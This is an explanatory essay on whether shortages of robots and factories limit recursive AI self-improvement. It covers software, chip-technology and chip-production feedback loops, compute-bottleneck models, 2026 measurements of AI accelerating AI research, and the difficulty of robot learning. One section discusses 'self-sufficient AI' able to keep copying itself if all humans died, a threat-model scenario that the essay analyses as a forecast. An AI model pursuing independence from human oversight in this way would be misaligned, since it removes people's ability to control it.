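# From knowledge work to physical production: whether the lack of robots and factories limits AI that improves itself

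## The argument and the three loops of self-improvement

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can write the control software for a factory, but people still install the factory's machines, bring them parts and repair them. Writing the software is knowledge work, meaning work whose inputs and outputs are information. Installing and repairing machines is physical work, meaning work that moves, shapes, tests or repairs material things. AI has advanced much further in knowledge work than robots have in physical work. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), AI now often completes very large programming jobs when the results are easy and cheap to check. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee said that in industry, a simple, durable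 robot commonly does 90% of a task and a person sets the box of parts next to it.

This gap bears on recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build better AI still. AI runs on chips, chips come out of factories, and the factories need mines, power plants and specialised machinery. People build and look after nearly all of it. Some writers conclude that the lack of robots and automated factories will slow self-improving AI, or stop it. In premises, the argument runs as follows:

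1. Sustained self-improvement needs more or better physical equipment, above all chips and the power to run them.
2. Making that equipment takes physical work.
3. Skill at knowledge work does not soon bring skill at physical work.
4. So self-improvement will slow to the pace of physical industry.

Premise 1 depends heavily on the word "sustained". Better algorithms make AI more capable on existing chips, so the premise needs evidence about how far software research can improve AI before the gains run out. Premise 2 is hard to dispute, but it leaves open who does the work. Chip factories and attempts to build machines that make their own parts offer the best evidence on that question.

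Most of the disagreement concerns premise 3, and the evidence comes from robots, driverless cars and automated laboratories. *And then we get the robots*, published in Inference Magazine, makes a careful case for the premise. Testing whether a new AI researcher is better than the last one requires only a computer. Testing whether a new algorithm improves a robot requires running the robot, which costs more and takes longer. Simulation helps, but it is an imperfect substitute for physical tests, such as checking whether a touch sensor survives a month of intense use. The main question is therefore how much hardware design could happen in simulation. One reader objected that AI could skip the robotics research and operate the robots itself. People learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control (teleoperation) in hours, the reader argued, and an AI that could not do the same would be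 a poor candidate for an intelligence explosion. This is a good objection to the claim that AI would lack the skill to use robots, but AI would still be limited by the number of robots available.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that physical industry keeps roughly its present pace. If AI helped people or robots build factories several times faster than companies do today, progress that slowed "to the pace of physical industry" might not be very slow. Estimates of how fast automated industry could grow are relevant to this assumption.

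### From Good's machine to the present

Self-improvement was already among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name (Hall, 2007, *Self-improving AI*). The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument about self-improving machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would make the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

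Every step in Good's argument concerns designing the machine rather than building it. The four premises above are in effect an attempt to add the building step.

Later writers changed the argument's vocabulary more than its structure. In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term "seed AI" for a first system, slightly better than people at general problem-solving, that would start designing its successors. By 2017, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, he preferred to ask how the power of a cognitive system scales with more resources and further optimisation. Hall reported that sceptics had come to call the idea of an AI that learns and improves itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy", and that attempts to build one had failed for half a century.

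That record is now a weak guide. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies. But AI's contribution to AI research does not yet amount to an intelligence explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* separates three claims that are often made together: that some quantity, such as the general intelligence of AI, grows; that its growth accelerates; and that the acceleration brings a break in human history. A person can accept that AI improves AI and still doubt that the growth accelerates.

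### Three loops with different time lags

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill split self-improvement into three feedback loops. All three lead to better AI, but they differ in what work AI takes over and how long each cycle takes.

| Loop | What goes in | What comes out | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI does the research and engineering of AI companies | Better algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new leading model |
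| Chip technology | AI does the cognitive research and design work of chip companies and their suppliers | Better chips from the same number of factories | Many months to refit factories and print a stock of chips |
| Chip production | AI and robots do all the work of mining, transport, construction and factory operation | More chips | Years to build a new factory |

The software loop has almost no physical step, since it uses chips already in place. Its lag can also be much shorter than three months, because developers can improve a model after its main training, for example by fine-tuning it on new data.

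The chip technology loop is harder to classify. Davidson and his colleagues count it as virtual because AI would take over only the thinking done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. But developing a better chip still involves physical experiments and manufacturing. How soon an improvement takes effect depends on what it changes. A factory can often start printing a new chip design without delay, but an improvement to ASML's EUV machines, which print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, has to wait until people have built the new machines and installed them in a factory. Existing factories and staff can do the physical work in this loop, so a shortage of robots would not hold it up.

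Only the chip production loop needs machines to take over physical work. In the fullest version, robots build chip factories, the factories make chips, and the chips are used to train better AI, which designs better robots. The fastest part of this loop is the final assembly of a factory, and the slowest is producing the machines that make the tools used to build EUV lithography machines.

Forethought expects AI to take over the loops in the order of the table. AI companies can generate the data they need to automate their own software work. Chip research comes second because it depends more on tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill, which passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robotics, where AI has progressed relatively slowly. The earlier loops would keep running as later ones start, so Forethought distinguishes three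 kinds of explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop, an "AI-technology" explosion adds chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three loops.

The argument from physical work applies with full force only to the full-stack explosion. In the AI-technology explosion, it applies only to the months that factories take to adopt and print new designs. It does not apply to a software explosion until software gains run out, which is why premise 1 matters so much. Davidson and his colleagues expect AI to shorten the lags, for instance by finding quicker ways to build chip factories, though they offer this as a judgement about future innovation, not a measured result.

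### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

"Automated" can describe anything from a machine that barely manages a job to one that makes people unnecessary. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed three thresholds in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, using agriculture as an example. If nobody could do any farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle, output would fall by 100%, and people would starve, just as they would have in the year 1000.

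Machines reach adequacy in a sector when they can first produce some output without people. They reach parity when removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. They reach supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess is past that point, because a human partner adds expense without improving a strong program's play.

Let Y(H, M) be a sector's output with its people H and its machines M. Adequacy means Y(0, M) > 0, parity means Y(0, M) > Y(H, 0), and supremacy means Y(0, M) > Y(H, M). All three depend on what machines can produce without people, so a large contribution from machines is not enough to meet any of them. Cotra guesses that farming would lose well over 90% of its yield without modern machinery, but it has not reached even adequacy because Y(0, M) is still zero.

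Cotra applies the thresholds to two domains that she expects to set the pace for all others, which gives six milestones. The first domain, AI research, is the knowledge work of improving AI. The second, AI production, is the whole physical chain that makes and runs AI, from mines and power plants to chip factories and data centres.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | With no researchers, AI still makes some progress | With no workers, machines still turn out some chips and power |
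| Parity | Losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the researchers | Losing the AI and robots would cut output more than losing the workers |
| Supremacy | Progress would speed up if the researchers left | Output would rise if the workers left |

In 2026 Cotra judged that AI research was close to adequacy but probably not there. She thought that large teams of AI agents, left alone, would get stuck within weeks, though she would not be totally shocked to learn that the milestone had already passed. Nobody is likely to notice when it is reached, since no company would hand its research to AI that could barely manage it. Cotra had earlier defined "full automation" of AI research as the point at which dismissing the leading company's whole technical staff would cause a slowdown of less than 25%, which is somewhat beyond parity. AI production is much further behind. In the debate with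 Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the present AI population.

Premise 3 amounts to the claim that supremacy in AI research could arrive long before adequacy in AI production. Cotra expects the gap to be short. She thinks AI that had reached supremacy in research would learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate actuators, the devices such as motors that turn a control signal into movement. The remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and manufacturing enough actuators. That is still a lot of work, because manufacturing actuators is physical, and its pace depends on people and their factories until machines can do it.

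### AI that could survive without people

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines the end point of this progression as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, industry and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

According to the post, which appeared in Planned Obsolescence, the AI systems would have to maintain and eventually replace the power plants, the chips and the buildings that house them just to keep running. To multiply, they could at first run more copies on the same hardware by making their code more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and new sources of power. To keep growing over the long run, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with pollution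 from their own industry.

Capability alone would not be enough. Suppose AI could run and repair a power plant through robots, but companies had kept people in those jobs. If the people died, the AI might not build the robots in time to save the grid. Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as a strength of the definition, because she expects companies to automate as soon as they can. She thinks the milestone will more likely than not come within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years.

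Self-sufficiency is a much stricter condition than self-improvement. An AI that designs its successors while people build the chips is improving itself, even though it would not last long without those people. In industry as Lee describes it, machines take over 95% to 99% of a job and a person does the rest. AI could improve itself a great deal under those conditions without being self-sufficient. Evidence that robots cannot replace the last workers is therefore strong evidence against self-sufficient AI but only weak evidence against recursive self-improvement.

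### Delay, cap or prevention

The conclusion that physical work holds back self-improvement comes in three strengths.

The mildest version of the argument is that a lack of robots and factories delays AI self-improvement. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from the contrast that companies can copy software, whereas robots are physical objects. Another reader of the Inference Magazine article described how the delay might happen. In this scenario, superintelligent AI arrives when robots are still too few and too limited to replace people. People then do the physical side of the research and build the factories, and the loop between research, robots, energy and chips gradually speeds up until it no longer needs human labour. The reader expected this sequence to take a long time because factories and power plants take years to build.

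In two of the scenarios that Davidson and his colleagues find plausible, AI progress has to wait for industry to expand. In the "gradual" scenario, software and chip technology cannot sustain acceleration by themselves, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress in 2020 to 2024 before becoming extremely fast. In the "bumpy" scenario, a burst of software progress fades and a slower industrial expansion takes over. Only the "rapid" scenario removes most of the wait, because software advances enough to shorten the industrial lags before it levels off.

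A stronger claim is that physical work caps self-improvement. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, supplies the arithmetic. If a share p of some work becomes s times faster and the rest keeps its old speed, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. However large s grows, the result stays below 1 / (1 − p). The discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* has an example from AI research: if AI gives little help with activities that make up 1% of the workload, progress can become at most 100 times faster. With 10% of the work in that position, the limit would be ten times. These are limits on speed, and fairly generous ones. They also hold only while the slow share stays slow. Once machines speed up part of the remaining physical work, the ceiling rises.

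In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives an economic version of the cap. He divides the economy into an intelligence sector, where AI scales quickly, and a physical sector, which grows slowly. He treats the two as complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. In the extreme case where they combine in fixed proportions, extra intelligence adds no output once physical capacity is the scarcer of the two. How tight the cap is in practice depends on how easily good planning can replace machines and manual labor, and on whether the physical sector must grow slowly.

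The strongest claim is that physical limits will stop AI from improving before it can take over physical work. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues from "the physical reality of computation" against artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a passage reproduced in Appel (2025), *Quoting Tim Dettmers*, he complains that people discuss superintelligence and hardware progress as if they were philosophical thought experiments, when "computation is physical". He is right about that, and it implies that improvement uses resources and ends somewhere. But it does not show that improvement will end before AI can take over physical work, as the claim requires.

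AI that has used up the internet needs new data from the physical world, and the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes sending robots to collect it. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* objects that AI would have to solve robotics first to get those robots. That would defeat the proposal if AI had to start from nothing, but people can build the early robots and steer them by remote control to gather data. Even Lee, who gave a 10% or 20% chance that self-sufficient AI never arrives, would not defend "never" as a strong thesis. He thought that enough smart AI would probably find some way, though perhaps only with a different kind of technology that took decades to develop.

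## How far AI can improve without new hardware

An AI company with a fixed stock of chips can use them to train new models, run finished models for customers and staff, or run experiments, which are mostly trial training runs that test whether an idea works. In the software loop, AI does the research and the chips stay the same, so nothing has to be built. If AI researchers find a way for a model to do its usual work with half the computing, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and the larger workforce then looks for the next improvement.

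Researchers measure such gains in effective compute, the computing power that older algorithms would have needed to get the same result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both of his claims can be true because researchers need chips to test new ideas, including those that reduce the computing power needed to train the final model.

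Software gains come from better data as well as better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Both improvements work on old chips. But the runs were about ten million times smaller than a run of 10^26 operations, so the balance could be different at full size.

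*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical model, lists what might run short as AI keeps improving itself: human labour for the parts of research that AI cannot do, data, and computing power for training, for experiments and for running the AI researchers. Better algorithms directly ease the shortage of computing power for running the AI researchers, but they help less with experiments. A more efficient algorithm gets more out of the computing power used for a test, but also out of the computing power used for the finished models, so a test at nearly full scale still takes about the same share of the chips.

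### The ceiling on research speed

Economists have a standard formula for work that needs two inputs. Let Y be the speed of research, K the computing power for experiments, and L the research labour of people and AI together. Then

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on computing power, and r describes how well one input can replace the other. At r = 1 the inputs are interchangeable, and when r is below zero, a shortage of either one limits output. Many papers instead use the elasticity of substitution, σ, where r = (σ − 1)/σ, so a negative r corresponds to a σ below 1.

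A fixed stock of chips can be modelled by holding K at 1 while L grows without limit, with K, L and Y all equal to 1 today. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a^(1/r). With a = 0.5, the ceiling is 2 times today's speed for r = −1, 4 times for r = −0.5 and 32 times for r = −0.2. At r = 0 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), known as the Cobb–Douglas form, and Y has no ceiling.

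| r | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | Speed with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |

With ten times the labour, the speeds range only from 1.8 to 3.2, although the ceilings range from 2 to infinity. A company could therefore see AI speed up its research considerably and still not know whether the speed was near the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on the weight a. For r = −0.5, lowering a from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 4 to about 11.

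### Why estimates of r disagree

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It examines how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If companies switch readily to the cheaper input, the two are good substitutes and σ is high.

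The first model counts raw computing power and gives σ = 2.58, which corresponds to r of about 0.6. At that value there is no ceiling, and more AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips. The second model counts the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives σ = −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0 the ceiling is 1, so extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

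Both results come from the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of computing for labor. But the largest models grew, so the price of one experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that researchers cannot do without them.

The data are not enough to determine which model is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, even though that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. The first model has better data, but if it were correct, controlling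 for the size of training runs should not have changed the result as much as it did.

The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Better researchers could choose their tests more carefully and try ideas at small scale first. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, the same chips would allow a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu show that small tests do not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion if AI extrapolates from them only as well as people do. If AI became steadily better at extrapolating, the limit on improvement without new hardware would rise. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to check an idea at large scale.

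In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers a related problem. Some algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, so past estimates of software progress may include gains that depended on new chips. In an example with invented numbers, a company's new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones at the new model's size, but only 2.5 times at the old model's size. Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because AI companies probably measure progress every few months, before their training runs have grown much. He is guessing about unpublished practice, and he asks the companies to publish the figures that would test his guess.

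Even without a tight ceiling, acceleration requires that new ideas not become too hard to find. Whitfill and Wu write the rate at which algorithm quality A improves as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here F is the two-input formula and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether improvements become easier or harder as algorithms get better, and λ is at most 1 because parallel researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If labour can replace computing power (σ above 1), growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1. If it cannot (σ below 1), φ alone must be greater than 1, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so in their view the chance of a software explosion depends largely on σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also derives conditions for such an explosion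 but deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so its results cannot be used to answer this objection.

### What AI companies and evaluators measured in 2026

The most detailed measurement of AI speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers'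 models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. The bottleneck finding bears directly on premise 1, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

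Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a Cobb–Douglas function that weights labour and experiments equally, so labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. She settles on roughly 10 times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12 times.

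These figures depend on r being zero. With r = −0.5 and fixed computing power for experiments, tripling research speed would take about 42 times the labour, and with r = −1 no amount of labour would be enough. Solid evidence of a threefold speed-up on fixed chips would therefore count against a tight ceiling. Anthropic's experience is not such evidence, because its stock of chips was probably not fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In the model he uses, where progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, doubling that computing power alone raises progress by about 37%. Once he accounts for growth in computing power, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

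The timing of Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 has another possible explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which trains a model by rewarding it for solving problems. Commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have made the same improvement later. On this account, each company sped up once, and progress at the frontier of AI did not become four times as fast.

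That explanation does not fully account for newer data from OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well 13 of OpenAI's models predict code that they did not see in training. The prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to early 2026. The measurement covers only the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning, so reasoning training cannot have produced the change directly. But larger training runs also reduce the error, so the trend alone cannot show how much of the change came from better algorithms, or how much AI helped to find them.

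Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

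METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task had a clear measure of success, and people stayed involved throughout.

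AI working alone did much worse on a more open problem. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics chips to invent a new training method. Their methods were compared with a recent human invention that the models had never seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical runs, which let random variation inflate their results. Two newer models that already knew the human method also failed to match it fully, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem. This result is compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, where people could choose the questions and discard bad results. It suggests that, for now, the software loop needs human judgement, which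 more robots would not replace.

### How much room each loop has

Even a fast loop eventually runs out of improvements. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how far each loop could go, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints. It measures progress in orders of magnitude, each a tenfold increase in effective compute. The table combines these limits with Forethought's rough odds that each loop, once automated, would accelerate by itself.

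| Loop | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13 | About 50% |
| Chip technology | About 6 | About 65% |
| Chip production | About 5 on Earth, 14 with all the sun's energy | About 80% |

Davidson and colleagues estimated the room for software improvement by comparing AI training with human learning. They put a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 operations and assumed that training a future GPT-6 would take 10^29, which is five orders of magnitude more. They then added 4 to 12 orders, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably did not find the best learning algorithm. The total is 9 to 17 orders, with a midpoint of 13. This is a rough guess that depends on the starting point. If a model trained with 10^26 operations could match a top human expert, the gap to human learning would be two orders instead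 of five, and the midpoint would fall to about ten.

The estimate for chip technology has firmer physics behind it. Current chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, would allow about 3 × 10^19 if each operation erases about ten bits. That leaves room for six and a half orders of magnitude of improvement, but present kinds of chip could achieve only about two of them. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

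Energy limits how far chip production can grow. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity at the time of the estimate. Their share could grow perhaps a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would give AI about 300,000 times as much energy, or about five orders of magnitude more.

If the software estimate is roughly right, AI could still improve a lot on existing chips despite a limit on research speed. Davidson mentions rumours that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, an improvement of 13 orders of magnitude would take 13 years. Doubling the speed of research would cut this to six and a half years, quadrupling it to a little over three, and multiplying it by 32 to about five months. These times are too optimistic, because ideas become harder to find and the past rate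 relied on a growing supply of chips. In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, the burst of software progress fades after only about three orders of magnitude. But a chip factory takes years to build, and software could improve a lot in that time even under a fairly tight limit on research speed.

### Which loops a lack of robots can block

The software loop can continue without robots. A chip shortage could limit it to a few times today's speed, or prevent any speed-up if Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, but that shortage exists whether people or machines build the chips. People also keep adding to the supply, at a pace set by chip factories, so even in the worst case software research would still advance about as fast as new chips allowed.

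People already do the physical work in chip technology, so without robots that work would take as long as it does now. AI could still speed up the design work between experiments. Whether that would make the whole cycle of design and experiment much faster depends on how many experiments AI could avoid or replace with simulation.

The lack of robots does block the loop in chip production. AI can help people plan factories and find faults, but until machines can build and run the factories, the labour that makes chips will not grow in step with AI. Premise 1 is too strong if "sustained" means a few more years of improvement, because software and better chip designs could provide that much. It is much more plausible for growth that continues after those gains run out, and it would apply sooner if large experiments are as hard to replace as the second model implies.

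## How AI learns to control a robot, and why it is harder than text

Machines cannot take over the physical work of chip production until AI can control them reliably. According to premise 3, skill at knowledge work will not soon give AI that control. Over the past ten years, the methods for building language software and robot controllers have largely merged, and in September 2026 researchers began steering robot arms with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The premise was easy to believe when engineers still used different methods for the two.

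### One movement, from camera to motor

The usual controller is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Google announced the first one, RT-2, in 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift.

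RT-2 ran in a data centre. It received the instruction and a camera image over the network and returned eight numbers, including three for the position of the robot's gripper, three for its angle, and one for how far it should open. Other software then calculated how far each joint had to turn to bring the gripper there, and the motors turned the joints. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new image, and the cycle started again. It might take dozens of cycles to move one can.

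RT-2, Google's model for controlling robots, could pick out a photograph of Taylor Swift even though she did not appear in the robot training data, because Google had started from a model trained on text and images from the internet. Google had to collect the data on movements separately. It built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots, and over 17 months workers steered the robots through more than 130,000 tasks, such as opening drawers and putting objects in them.

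RT-2 was also slow. Its largest version produced only one to three commands a second (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). Many later models output a short sequence of movements at a time, so the arm keeps moving while the computer works out the next sequence. But the arm is then following a plan based on a slightly old image, which is a problem if something slips.

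### Three ways to teach a robot

Google's kitchen workers were teaching robots to imitate them. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. The network then learns to output the movement the person made when the cameras showed a similar scene. This works well in situations that closely resemble the demonstrations. But if the robot grips a towel slightly off centre, the next image differs from the examples, so its next movement is likely to be worse, which takes it even further from the situations it learned from. If nothing goes wrong in the demonstrations, the robot learns little about how to recover from errors.

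With reinforcement learning, a robot is rewarded for its own successful attempts, so it can find techniques that nobody demonstrated and learn from its mistakes. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), reports that ByteDance's GR-RL system threads shoelaces through eyelets with 83% success, though about five times more slowly than a person. But each attempt on a real robot is slow, wears down its parts and may need someone to put the objects back.

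Simulation avoids these problems by moving the practice into a computer. It works well for walking and balance. The American company Figure, which makes humanoid robots, trained the whole-body controller of its Helix 02 system using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and reinforcement learning in simulation. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*.

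Simulation is much less reliable for handling objects. Grasping depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with the microscopic roughness of a surface, and these are very hard to measure or model, as Goldberg (2025) explains in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in Science Robotics. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass, so a robot that does well in simulation can still fail with the real object.

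### Moravec's paradox and the missing data

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at chess-like reasoning and very hard to make them match a small child at seeing and moving. The usual explanation for Moravec's paradox, as this is known, is that animals have been refining perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to people even though they require a lot of computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave picking up a glass and folding laundry as present-day examples of the paradox in an interview with Chen (2025), *What robots can (and can’t) do in 2025*.

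A second explanation, which emerged with language models, is that robots have less data to learn from. AI companies could train language models on the enormous amount of reasoning people have written down, but hardly anyone has recorded the forces and joint angles involved in tying a parcel.

Goldberg estimated the size of this gap. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperation data set reported by August 2025 held about one year of robot time, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, gathering a robot data set as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years. YouTube has roughly 35,000 years of video, but software cannot yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images.

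This number describes the gap at 2025 rates of collection, and it is a poor forecast because companies have since begun to collect data much faster. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, the company first tried to buy recordings of human activity, but suppliers could not meet its standards, so it built an app that people use to record themselves. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week and that the data set, called Index, grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate, which is about 2,100 years of experience per year, collecting 100,000 years would take about 48 years, or less if the app keeps growing.

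But Index records people, whose joints and hands differ from a robot's, so its recordings may not be able to stand in for robot data. Physical Intelligence, a start-up founded by former Google roboticists, found that its models began to benefit from human video only as their earlier robot training became more varied. Models with little robot training represented human and robot movements as unrelated, but with more robot training these representations overlapped and performance on unfamiliar tasks improved. If that holds generally, robot data would help AI use a much larger stock of human data.

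Goldberg agrees that large models trained on data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disputes only how soon. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia expect humanoids that can replace factory workers within a few years, according to The Robot Report. Goldberg would rather combine learned models with conventional engineering, put robots to work on narrow jobs and let them collect data as they go. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years from parcel-sorting machines. But all of it concerns parcels, and a general-purpose robot needs more varied data.

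A shortage of training data currently limits robotics more than computing power does. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest robotics models for handling objects were trained with about 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields. With enough data, robotics companies could therefore increase their training runs a hundredfold on existing hardware.

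### How small errors add up

If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job, then the whole job succeeds with probability p^n. A 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, but only 36% of the time when each step is 95% reliable.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 61 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 4% |
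| 95%, with one retry | 99% | 95% | 86% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 54% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 94% |

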